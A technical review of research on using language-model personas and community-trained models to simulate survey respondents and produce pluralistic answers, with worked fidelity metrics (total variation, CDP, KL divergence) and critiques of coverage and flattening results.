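A generated life story is a label plus a biography, which a model usually writes. The model might add that the shopkeeper opened her shoe shop in 1998, worries about the rent and drives her mother to the clinic on Thursdays. These details will probably make the answer more specific, but the model invented all of them.

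A profile built from survey records describes a real person by her age, her job and her answers to earlier questions, perhaps on taxes or air pollution. The model then predicts how she would answer another question. Researchers can test the prediction against a real answer they left out of the profile. The profile usually contains little about her reasons, though, because most survey questions only let people pick an option.

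In a long interview, a person can give their reasons in their own words. Interviews are expensive, and anyone who has two hours with a care worker could ask her about the car plan directly. They are more useful when the same transcript can help answer many later questions.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a persona's value as evidence depends on where its content comes from. An invented person, however plausible, isn't equivalent to a sampled respondent. For example, the opinions of a thousand invented shopkeepers don't show how many real shopkeepers oppose a plan.

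*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that richer profiles of respondents beat a baseline on most measures of fidelity. Estimates of the overall share giving each answer improved most consistently, while exact matches with individual answers improved less. Groupings based on the simulated answers agreed only weakly with the real groupings. Such a simulation might therefore estimate roughly how many residents want a charge without identifying which ones do.

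### The early survey experiments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) did much to start this line of research with *Out of One, Many*. They had GPT-3, an early base model, answer as real participants in US surveys, using short descriptions of each person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. The model's answers reproduced many of the patterns in the participants' answers.

This was a striking result for a model of that age, but the personas came from real survey records, so it doesn't show that invented biographies would work as well. Reproducing a known survey is also a limited test. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) point out in *CoMPosT* that a model may have memorised published results, and that multiple-choice answers don't show how well it would write an opinion in full.

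In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of US demographic groups and found large mismatches. Steering the models toward a group by describing one of its members in the prompt reduced the mismatches only modestly.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people at length, put each transcript into a model's prompt, and had the model answer surveys that the same person had taken. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers had participants retake the surveys two weeks later and divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers and her simulation matches 60 per cent of them, the simulation scores 0.75. Simulations based on interviews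 were more accurate than those based on demographic descriptions, and their accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups.

That is good evidence that real content makes a persona more faithful. But it covers only people who had already been interviewed, so it gives no reason to trust a simulated care worker when nobody has talked to a real one.

### A correct total can hide errors about each group

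Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two groups' answers also applies to simulated people. Suppose half of a city's residents own a car and half don't, and a charge on drivers has the support of 80 per cent of the residents without cars and 20 per cent of the car owners. A simulation that reverses the groups still gets the overall support right:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

Wu and Bodhwani measure the error with total variation distance:

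TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P and Q are two distributions of answers and the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. The result is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. For the whole city it is 0. For each group it is ½ (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6, so six in ten simulated answers would have to change.

The errors cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size. If 70 per cent of residents had no car, true support would be 62 per cent but the model's estimate would be 38 per cent, and a poll of the whole city would reveal the error.

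Despite a reversal like this, an answer based on the simulation would include both support for the charge and opposition to it, so it would get full marks for coverage and validity. But it might also say, falsely, that car owners mostly want the charge and that people without cars mostly oppose it. The model would probably supply a plausible reason for each claim. A reader who wanted to understand car owners would do better with an answer that said only "some people want a charge, because it reduces traffic but still lets people drive".

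To detect such errors, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model with and without the persona:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

Here P₀ is the distribution of the model's answers without a persona, P_s is the distribution with one, P_H is the real group's distribution, and D is a distance such as total variation. A positive Δ means that the persona brought the model closer to the group. Suppose the model without a persona supports the charge half the time, which puts it 0.3 away from residents without cars. When the reversed model answers as one of these residents, the distance is 0.6, so Δ is −0.3, which means that the persona changed the answers a great deal but moved them further from the group's.

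Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing simulations on questions where real groups hardly differ. If car owners and everyone else feel the same about street lighting, a simulation in which they disagree about it probably reflects stereotypes.

### Why a model may give an outsider's picture

A model prompted to speak as a shopkeeper may draw more on what others write about shopkeepers than on what shopkeepers write themselves, because it learns which statements tend to accompany the word "shopkeeper". A shopkeeper who complains online about delivery times has little reason to mention her job, and a text that does mention shopkeepers may well be by a journalist, a council officer or an annoyed cyclist.

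Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, gave this explanation and tested its main prediction. Their studies involved 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from people who had it and imitations by people who didn't. They had four models answer as each identity, 100 times per question, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

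The researchers asked what it's like to live with each identity in American society, and compared the answers using six measures of similarity for each of four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per identity, the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. These counts overstate the independent evidence, because the six measures score the same answers. The researchers found no such effect on tasks like judging whether a message was toxic, where the personas made little difference to the answers.

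The errors are easy to recognise in the text. When asked to write about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Similarly, a simulated wheelchair user might write only about ramps, while a real one may care most about air quality or rent.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why some groups fare worse. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so the people who bring it up are often not White. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often discussed by others. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them directly.

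Names may work better than labels, because text often appears with its author's name but not the author's race. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually brought the answers closer to those of Black men and Black women, though not in every model, and it helped less for White men and women. The method doesn't work for groups that can't be identified by name, such as shopkeepers or wheelchair users.

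The four models date from 2023 or earlier. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text. They make no claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it, and such training might avoid the problem.

### Losing the disagreements within a group

Models speaking as a group also tend to understate the group's internal disagreements. In the same study, all four models gave less varied answers than real members of each group on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three.

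The missing variety can matter more than the average opinion. When the models wrote as non-binary people, they often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real participants' accounts were more complicated, and one explained that he uses both "he" and "they". In the car case, fifty simulated shopkeepers might all fear losing customers, although some real shopkeepers expect to gain business from people walking past.

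Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in simulated answers to training that rewards the most probable text. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and its answers reached the human level of variety only on the measure that counts unusual words.

Some tests of simulation reward this flattening. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided 2,012 World Values Survey respondents in Singapore into 98 subgroups, such as "Chinese, Buddhist", and asked models for each subgroup's most common answer to 214 questions. If 40 per cent of shopkeepers want to keep access, 35 per cent want a charge and 25 per cent want exemptions, a model that always says "keep access" gets a perfect score while leaving out the views of the other 60 per cent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge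 that their target may silence minority views within a subgroup.

Even with this simplified target, GPT-4.1 was right only 57.4 per cent of the time on 48 subgroups that combined two attributes. Its average error was about 18 per cent of the scale, or 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10. On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer, so a model could get those right without using the persona. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

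Tan and colleagues found that models were better at emulating young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Seven small open models averaged 48.9 per cent accuracy for Chinese people aged 16 to 24 but 38.1 per cent for Malay people aged 35 to 44. Training these models on survey answers raised accuracy considerably but made the size of their errors more unequal between subgroups. Some models also refused to answer a few questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, where the range of views matters most.

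### Exaggerating what sets a group apart

A simulation can also make a group too distinctive. Cheng and colleagues define a caricature as a text that exaggerates the persona's features instead of responding to the topic. In one of their examples, GPT-4 discussed computers and electronics when writing as "a person", but concentrated on identity when writing about the same topic as "a nonbinary person".

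Their method compares three sets of texts: those that the persona writes about the topic, those that an unspecified "person" writes about it, and those that the persona writes with no topic at all. A classifier first tries to distinguish the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it can't, the method finds no caricature. Otherwise the texts get an exaggeration score:

exaggeration = (s_both − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

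*s* measures how much closer the embeddings of a set of texts are to words typical of the persona than to words typical of the topic. The labels stand for texts with both persona and topic, with the topic alone, and with the persona alone. If the three values are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, in that order, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. This means the persona's texts on the topic are three quarters of the way from the topic-only texts to the persona-only texts.

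Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on 60 topics in an online forum setting, generating 100 texts for each combination. Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. General topics such as "health" led to more caricature than specific ones, so asking "Should the city charge drivers ten euros to enter the centre?" should produce less caricature than asking "What do you think about transport?"

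A text with a low score can still contain stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, yet one of its posts, written with no topic given, praised a new vacuum cleaner. The experiments used only the 2023 version of GPT-4, so the ranking of personas may have changed since.

More recent work suggests that the type of persona determines whether a simulation exaggerates or suppresses differences between groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compared simulated and real answers to six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and to a personality test in three. They measured how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries. For this they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Their score is

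CDP = CD_simulated / CD_human

where CD is the average divergence over all countries and questions. A CDP of 100 per cent means that the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Lower values indicate flattening, here in the sense of lost differences between groups, and higher values indicate caricature.

Three kinds of persona were tested on four open models, with 300 simulated respondents per country. When the prompt said only that a person was born and lives in a country, CDP was between 184 and 501 per cent. It was 44 to 99 per cent with one-line personas that a model had expanded into profiles, and 14 to 59 per cent with detailed profiles assembled from a fixed list of demographic traits, beliefs and habits.

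A researcher using the usual measures of accuracy would often choose the detailed profiles anyway. With Qwen3.5-27B on the values survey, the divergence between simulated and real answers within each country was 0.085 for detailed profiles and 0.247 for country labels. The detailed profiles were much closer to the real answers on average, but kept only 27 per cent of the differences between countries.

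A measure of overall accuracy would barely change if a simulation erased every difference between countries, because real countries' answers to the values survey differ less from one another than the simulations differ from the real answers. Chae and colleagues showed this by replacing each country's real distribution of answers with the international average. The resulting error was only 9.3 per cent of a typical simulation's error.

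The design may have caused some of the flattening. The detailed profiles used the same list of traits for every country, so an Indian persona was as likely as an Australian one to get any given belief. Detail seems to help when it comes from the person being simulated, as in the interview study, but arbitrary detail can hide what makes a group different.

CDP also does not detect the reversed-groups error. The real groups, at 80 and 20 per cent, are as far from their 50 per cent average as the reversed groups are, so the reversed simulation would score 100 per cent. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that two countries could swap positions without changing the score. A simulation can therefore have the right total and the right amount of disagreement but assign views to the wrong groups.

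### Can a model stay faithful to a complex persona?

Real people belong to several groups at once. A care worker, for example, may also be a cyclist and a conservative. *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark based on Nepali discussions of migration, tested personas that each specified an intent, a main driver, a value orientation and an emotion. Three native speakers labelled 108 generated texts without knowing which persona the model had received.

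The texts matched the specified intent 59.3 per cent of the time, the driver 75.0 per cent, the values 69.4 per cent and the emotion 76.9 per cent, but matched all four only 33.3 per cent of the time. *NepPlural* interprets this as difficulty combining several attributes. However, if errors on the four attributes were independent, only about 24 per cent of the texts would match on all of them, slightly fewer than the models achieved. Ordinary errors on single attributes are therefore enough to explain the drop.

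Two thirds of the texts fit a different person from the one requested. Even a perfect match would show only that the model had followed the description, not that Nepali migrants with those values would write such a text.

Automatic checks are not yet a good substitute for human judges of simulated answers, though a judge model may be able to check whether an answer expresses the right view. In the Singapore study, a judge model and three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years compared pairs of written answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the people was 0.631 on which answer better matched the surveyed value, but only 0.318 on which sounded more like the persona.

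### Do personas bring in more views?

A simulation can have high fidelity and still fail to cover every view. Suppose it gives all the invented city's positions their correct shares, except that complete closure gets 25 per cent instead of 15 and the objection from freedom gets none instead of 10. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but one of the five viewpoints is missing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for missing answers. Conversely, an inaccurate persona may improve coverage by happening to raise a view that other people hold.

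In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) tested how much personas help on Goodreads book reviews. They took 1,000 human reviews of each book, split them into sentences and used embeddings to group the sentences into topics. They described each review by how often it touched on each topic, and grouped the reviews into five "perspectives", each a typical mix of topics. They then counted how many of the human topics and perspectives appeared at least once in reviews written by models.

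Each model wrote 100 reviews of each of 100 books in three ways: with an ordinary prompt at a temperature of 0.7, with the same prompt at 1.5, and with a different persona for each review. The table gives average coverage as a percentage.

| Model | Topics, 0.7 | Topics, 1.5 | Topics, personas | Perspectives, 0.7 | Perspectives, 1.5 | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
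| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

Personas covered more topics than a high temperature did for three of the five models, but fewer for the two OLMo models. The paper's text says that personas did better for every model, but its table contradicts this. Coverage of perspectives was much lower throughout, and no model covered far more than half. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6 per cent.

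The gap is clearest in Gemini 2.5, whose reviews with personas touched on nearly every topic but covered only a third of the perspectives. This can happen if most reviews combine the topics in a similar way. A human reader may spend a whole review on a disappointing ending, while a model comments briefly on plot, characters and style each time. In the car case, fifty simulated residents might together mention air quality, deliveries, access and freedom, yet nearly all recommend a balanced compromise.

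The spread of opinion was also too narrow. In a smaller test on ten books, personas lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average rating from 4.07 stars to 3.48, close to the human average of 3.52. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary, was 0.70 for the model and 1.30 for people, so the personas still underrepresented readers who loved or hated a book.

These perspectives record what a review discusses, not what it concludes, so they are not quite viewpoints. The embeddings sometimes group praise and criticism of the same thing together, so some real disagreements are not counted. Majer and colleagues also fixed the number of perspectives at five, and a finer division might give different figures.

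Personas can also react to one another instead of answering separately. In *Plurals*, a system by Ashkinaze and colleagues, several personas deliberate while a moderator model oversees the discussion and can combine the results. A simulated delivery driver could point out that a total ban would stop her work, and another persona might then propose exemptions. Such exchanges could bring out positions that depend on hearing an objection. But the same model often plays every part, so if it doesn't produce the objection from freedom when the personas answer separately, discussion is unlikely to add it. Agreement among the personas is also weak evidence that real residents would agree.

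### Using personas only to prompt ideas

Personas may still be useful to someone who doesn't claim that they represent anyone. An imagined baker who mentions that flour arrives at five in the morning may lead the model to propose a closure that starts after the deliveries. If some residents turn out to hold that idea, it belongs in the answer, whether or not real bakers would put it that way or are the ones who care most.

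This use doesn't need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues asked models open questions, such as what harm might come from an app that lets people rent personalities, and counted how many distinct responses different kinds of persona produced. Random personas written by crowd workers, with details such as a favourite meal or a cat named George, gave the widest range on three of the four models. On the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. Asking without any persona generally gave the narrowest range. One of the measures overstated the range from random personas, because the answers often repeated details from the description that weren't viewpoints, such as the cat's name. Still, the result fits Yao's finding that one-line occupations broadened models' opinions more than simpler methods did.

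Labels for race or gender can also do harm even when nobody treats the answers as data. GPT-4 sometimes began with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. Details of daily life, such as "you deliver parcels before ten" or "you take your father to the clinic every week", are probably more useful for the car question. They suggest how the plan might affect someone without implying that everyone of a given race or gender thinks alike.

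Wang and colleagues counted how many different responses the personas produced, but didn't check whether real people held the views in them. A model can invent a position as easily as recall one, so someone has to compare the personas' ideas with surveys, published opinions or conversations with residents. Until then, the answer shouldn't attribute an idea to a group or present the number of personas that raised it as support. If thirty of fifty personas want exemptions, that number reflects the model and the choice of personas, and doesn't measure how many residents want them.

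Checking an idea is often easier than finding it. Once an imagined care worker has raised the problem of travelling between patients at night, someone can ask a few real care workers whether it worries them and what they would want instead. The answer can then give the real workers' views rather than the imagined worker's.

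## Do models trained on different communities widen the range?

A community model is a language model trained further on text from one community. Unlike a persona, which changes only the prompt, this training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which words it is likely to generate. If many people in that text describe a road charge as a tax on those who can't afford to live near their work, the model becomes more likely to produce that argument, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Because the model learns from what members of the community write themselves, it might avoid portraying them as outsiders see them, a problem Wang and colleagues found in personas.

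### Two models trained on partisan tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. From about 1.07 million active Twitter users in the United States, they identified 72,186 Republicans and 182,788 Democrats by which politicians each user followed. Users counted as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. Democrats were far more numerous on Twitter, so they had to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones.

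The researchers compared the models with a national survey from April 2020, just after the last of the tweets, in which people rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of the 30, each model completed a phrase such as "Dr. Fauci is the" 1,000 times. A classifier scored each completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the average was the model's rating. The researchers then checked whether the party whose model gave the higher rating also gave the higher rating in the survey.

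With the best of four phrasings, the community models were right 97.3 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs. The other three phrasings scored between 84.7 and 96.0 per cent. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 93.3 per cent at best when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", which is about one item in 30 below the community models' best score. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70 per cent.

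A simple search matched GPT-3's score by looking for each surname or group name in the two parties' tweets and averaging the sentiment of the tweets it found. This makes sense, because between 65 and 70 per cent of the community models' completions to the best phrasing already appeared in the training tweets. A copied tweet is at least something a member of the community wrote, but the result is weak evidence that the models could express a community's view on a question its members hadn't discussed.

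The models picked up some disagreement within a party. The Republican model's three most likely words after "Dr. Fauci is a" were "liar" (3.0 per cent), "joke" (2.7 per cent) and "hero" (2.1 per cent). The Democratic model's most likely word was "hero", at 10.4 per cent. The survey test averages out such differences, and it doesn't measure the reasons for a party's view because it only checks which party likes someone more.

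### Six models and one answer

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, used community models to write answers that include several views. Their system works in four steps.

1. The researchers train six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an aligned model with 7 billion parameters. Three learn from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning social media.
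2. Each community model receives the question and writes a comment of up to 512 tokens.
3. A program puts the six comments into the prompt of another model, the main model, and tells it to comment on the situation with their help.
4. The main model writes one answer.

On the car question, the model trained on right-leaning news might object to a charge as another tax, while the one trained on left-leaning social media might want the centre closed completely. The main model would then combine their comments with those from the other four models. Its weights don't change, so it can be a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain.

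The system can also support the other two kinds of pluralism. For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, the main model produces a separate distribution of answers from each comment. A program then averages these distributions, weighting each community by, for example, its share of the population.

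Feng and colleagues measured coverage on 3,132 situations from the *Value Kaleidoscope* data, such as "taking down 4chan" (an anonymous internet forum). An answer counted as covering a value if an entailment model classified at least one of its sentences as implying the dataset's explanation of how that value bears on the situation. They compared their system with the main model alone, the main model prompted for diverse values and perspectives, and a version that consulted only the most suitable community model. Their two principal choices of main model were Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The system's coverage was 27.8 per cent higher than the best alternative's with one of these models and 50.3 per cent higher with the other.

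Adding the community models raised Llama 2 13B's coverage of the values from 17.1 to 29.4 per cent, which still left out about seven in ten. Measured coverage also depends heavily on which entailment model does the scoring. When ChatGPT was the main model, coverage was 29.0 per cent with the usual scorer and 54.9 per cent with a second one, although the system ranked above the alternatives with both. Not every main model benefited, as coverage rose from 21.3 to 38.8 per cent for Llama 3 8B but fell from 16.8 to 15.0 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

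People and GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. Both preferred Modular Pluralism to the diversity prompt, but the paper is inconsistent about the margins. In the text, Modular Pluralism's win rate is 45.8 per cent higher in the human comparison and 16.5 per cent higher in GPT-4's, but a figure caption swaps the two numbers. The text is probably right. GPT-4 judged 600 pairs, or 200 for each alternative if they were evenly split, and 16.5 per cent of 200 is 33 pairs, while 45.8 per cent would be 91.6.

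The main model can ignore the comments, so Feng and colleagues tested how far it followed them. On average, 51.2 per cent of the comments implied at least one sentence of the final answer, with 57.7 per cent for the social media models and 44.7 per cent for the news models. The test can overstate how much of the comments the main model used, because a comment with three arguments counts as used even if only one of them appears in the answer. The main model also added material of its own, since 33.8 per cent of the sentences in the answers didn't follow from any comment.

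The published examples suggest that the six models may not differ much. On whether to put an injured animal out of its misery, all six accepted killing it in some circumstances, and most recommended compassion. It's hard to guess which comments came from the left and which from the right. The view that all living creatures have a right to live came from the main model. The comments about 4chan were more useful because they included the point that closing the forum might drive its users to more hidden places.

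The training may explain the similarity. Mistral-7B-Instruct already answered in an assistant's even-handed manner, and each copy was trained on its new text only once, with settings that change the weights slowly. CommunityLM was trained on its tweets ten times and repeated many of them. A model probably needs training between these two extremes to learn a community's arguments without reciting its sentences.

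### Adding a missing community

Feng and colleagues also trained cultural models, one for each continent, on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms. When ChatGPT was the main model, coverage was 29.0 per cent with the political models, 25.8 per cent with the cultural models, and 37.8 per cent with a mixture of the two. This is the study's best evidence that a more varied pool widens the range, although some of the gain may come from having more comments.

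In another experiment, they added one model for Asia or Africa to the six political ones and checked how closely the system's answers matched surveys in Japan and India, or in Nigeria and Kenya. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance from the real distributions of survey answers by 5.2 per cent, and adding the African one reduced it by 6.7 per cent. The match for other countries stayed about the same.

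So developers can add a community without retraining the main model or disturbing the others. But the improvement is small, and it is in how often the system chooses each survey answer. The experiment doesn't show that written answers included more of the viewpoints people hold in Asia or Africa.

### Does the pool beat a simple request?

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health questions. Their coverage test has 1,649 situations, such as "abstain from vaccination", with about seven values each. All eight aligned main models had higher coverage when given a single sentence asking for diverse values and perspectives (30.5 per cent on average) than when used with the six community models (20.1 per cent). Seven of the eight also had higher coverage with no special instruction than with the community models.

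Part of this gap comes from length. The entailment model checks one sentence at a time, so a longer answer has more chances to match a value. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average when asked for diversity but only 5.2 when it summarised the comments. Coverage per sentence is slightly higher with the community models for six of the eight main models. That measure favours short answers, though, because the first few sentences can match the obvious values, leaving the less obvious ones for later sentences. Shetty and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare answers, and the diversity prompt did better than Modular Pluralism with both.

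Some views were already missing from the community models' comments. In a situation about donating a kidney when the donor has only one, Shetty and colleagues found that none of the six comments mentioned personal autonomy or religious belief, and the answer based on them left out both. With the diversity prompt, the main model mentioned cultural and religious beliefs without the community models' help.

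They also tested whether the trained community models covered more values than personas could. They described 60 health-related roles, such as a patient and a community health worker, and had GPT-4o pick the six most relevant to each situation. Mistral-7B then wrote a comment in each role. The six comments together covered 44.2 per cent of the values, compared with 47.8 per cent for the six community models. With ten roles, coverage rose to 49.4 per cent. The roles had an advantage because GPT-4o chose them to suit each situation, while the community models stayed the same. But choosing roles takes far fewer resources than training six models.

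Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, extended this with a system called EthosAgents. For each situation, a model invents six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One might be a public health official who puts collective wellbeing first. Another model comments as each persona, and the main model merges the comments as before. The table compares their results with those of Shetty and colleagues on the same health questions, as percentages of values covered.

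| Main model | No instruction | Diversity prompt | Community models | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

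The personas beat the community models with all seven main models. Zhong and colleagues leave the diversity prompt out of their comparison, but it beats the personas with four of the seven. Of the personas' three wins over the diversity prompt, the one with Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 25.5 instead of 42.7 for what seems to be the same run.

Better models may account for some of the personas' lead. DeepSeek-R1 generated the personas and Qwen2.5 7B generated their comments, and both are newer than the Mistral model that generated the community comments. With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model too, one persona gave 38.0 per cent coverage and six gave 44.3. One persona did much better than six community models in the same position, so the number of voices can't be the main reason for the difference.

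Health might just be a poor subject for models trained on political text, so Zhong and colleagues ran both systems on the test Feng and colleagues had used, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. The personas covered 30.0 per cent of the values and the community models covered 22.2 per cent. Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4 per cent for the community models with a main model of the same name, so the result seems to depend on how researchers run the system as well as on the subject.

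None of these coverage tests measures fidelity. Community models might represent views more faithfully than personas do, since they learn from real people's text, but testing this would require showing the comments to members of each community. The main models in these tests all date from 2024 or earlier. A newer one might summarise the comments better, but it might also cover more of the views unaided and so gain less from small models. *VISPA* (2026), a newer method for pluralistic answers, still uses both test sets and an entailment model to measure coverage, so its scores may have the same bias towards longer answers.

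### Training on survey answers

Training on survey answers can avoid the problem of unrepresentative text. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on SubPOP, a dataset of answers from 22 groups in the United States to 3,229 survey questions. Each model covers all the groups and learns to adjust its answers to the one named in the prompt, so the method combines a persona with community data.

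For each question, the model gives a probability to every answer option, and training reduces the difference between these probabilities and the group's real answers. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P_H ‖ P_M) = Σ P_H(y) log (P_H(y) / P_M(y))

where P_H(y) is the share of the group that chose answer *y*, P_M(y) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose 80 per cent of car owners oppose a charge and 20 per cent support it. A model that gets these shares right has a divergence of 0, and one that reverses them has a divergence of about 0.83, using natural logarithms. The penalty is greatest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. This discourages the model from always choosing a group's most common answer.

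Suh and colleagues tested the models with a distance measure that also accounts for the order of the options, so that confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "very unlikely". On questions that weren't in the training data, giving every option the same probability produced a distance of 0.178. The best prompts reduced it to 0.138–0.173, depending on the model, and training reduced it to 0.094–0.106. The lowest distance one could expect was 0.031, because even two samples of real people differ somewhat. By these figures, training reduced the error by 32 to 40 per cent compared with the best prompt, although the paper's text gives an upper figure of 46 per cent.

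All 22 groups benefited to a similar extent. The models also improved for groups that weren't in the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29, so leaving a group out of a survey dataset doesn't necessarily prevent improvement for that group. But these groups had familiar labels, and the result may not extend to people whose views have little in common with those of any group in the data.

Modular Pluralism scored 0.285 on the same questions, worse than giving every option the same probability. Yet it was better than a simple prompt at picking each group's most common answer, with an error rate of 55.6 per cent instead of 72.7. It probably scored poorly because it put too much probability on one answer, which is a form of flattening. Suh and colleagues attribute this partly to the aligned main model.

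Survey answers are a better guide to positions because polling organisations choose and weight respondents to represent the population. People who post a lot don't count for more, and each answer is recorded with the respondent's group. But survey answers seldom include reasons, so a model trained on them could estimate what share of car owners oppose a charge and would have to get their reasons from its earlier training. It also couldn't discover a position the survey left out. If the questionnaire asked only whether to close the centre, the answers wouldn't show who would prefer a charge.

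Comments from a community could therefore supply the reasons for its positions, and a model trained on survey answers could help check whether those positions are typical of the group. This would still leave out people who write little online and are too few in surveys.

### Which communities belong in the pool?

The pool of community models limits the range of views in the answer. If none of them produces the objection based on freedom, the answer will include it only if the main model adds it, but the pool was meant to supply views that the main model omits.

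The pools in these studies divide people mostly by politics. On the car question, a young Republican who cycles may agree more with a young Democrat who cycles than with an older Republican who drives. Six models trained on left, centre and right text won't necessarily bring out disagreements between generations or religions. Results from Modular Pluralism partly support this worry. Its accuracy in predicting a group's most common survey answer rose most for political parties, by 12.8 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent on average. With ChatGPT, accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points for parties but only 1.3 for religious groups. However, it also rose by 5.5 points for men and women, so political text is useful for other groups too.

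A community's text may also be unrepresentative of its members' views. A right-leaning newspaper shows what some conservatives read, but its journalists may hold different views from its readers. Forum posts overrepresent people who like to argue online. CommunityLM selected its users by whom they followed, which left out about three quarters of the original 1.07 million, including everyone who followed politicians from both parties. Those people may well hold positions between the two sides. Both its models rated Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, quite highly, which Jiang and colleagues think probably reflects who uses Twitter.

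A single model for a division as large as Asia could easily hide the differences between Japan and India. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) instead proposes community models for individual states, metropolitan areas or congressional districts, trained on posts whose authors' location is known. On a local question such as the car plan, people's views may well depend more on where they live than on how they vote, but smaller communities have less text to train a model on.

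The system's builders must decide how finely to divide people and whom to leave out. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful groups could use the same method to get their views into answers, and that a badly chosen pool of models could reinforce stereotypes. Groups can also overlap, so a view repeated by three similar models may look more popular than it is unless the aggregator accounts for the overlap.

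### What does another community cost?

Computing power is often the smaller expense. Feng and colleagues estimate that six models with 7 billion parameters each would add about 10 per cent (42/405) to the compute of a main model with 405 billion. With a main model of 13 billion parameters, the same six would add more than three times the main model's own compute. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to process the six models' comments, which can add about 3,000 tokens to the prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* avoids both the extra models and the longer prompt by training one small model to give the range by itself.

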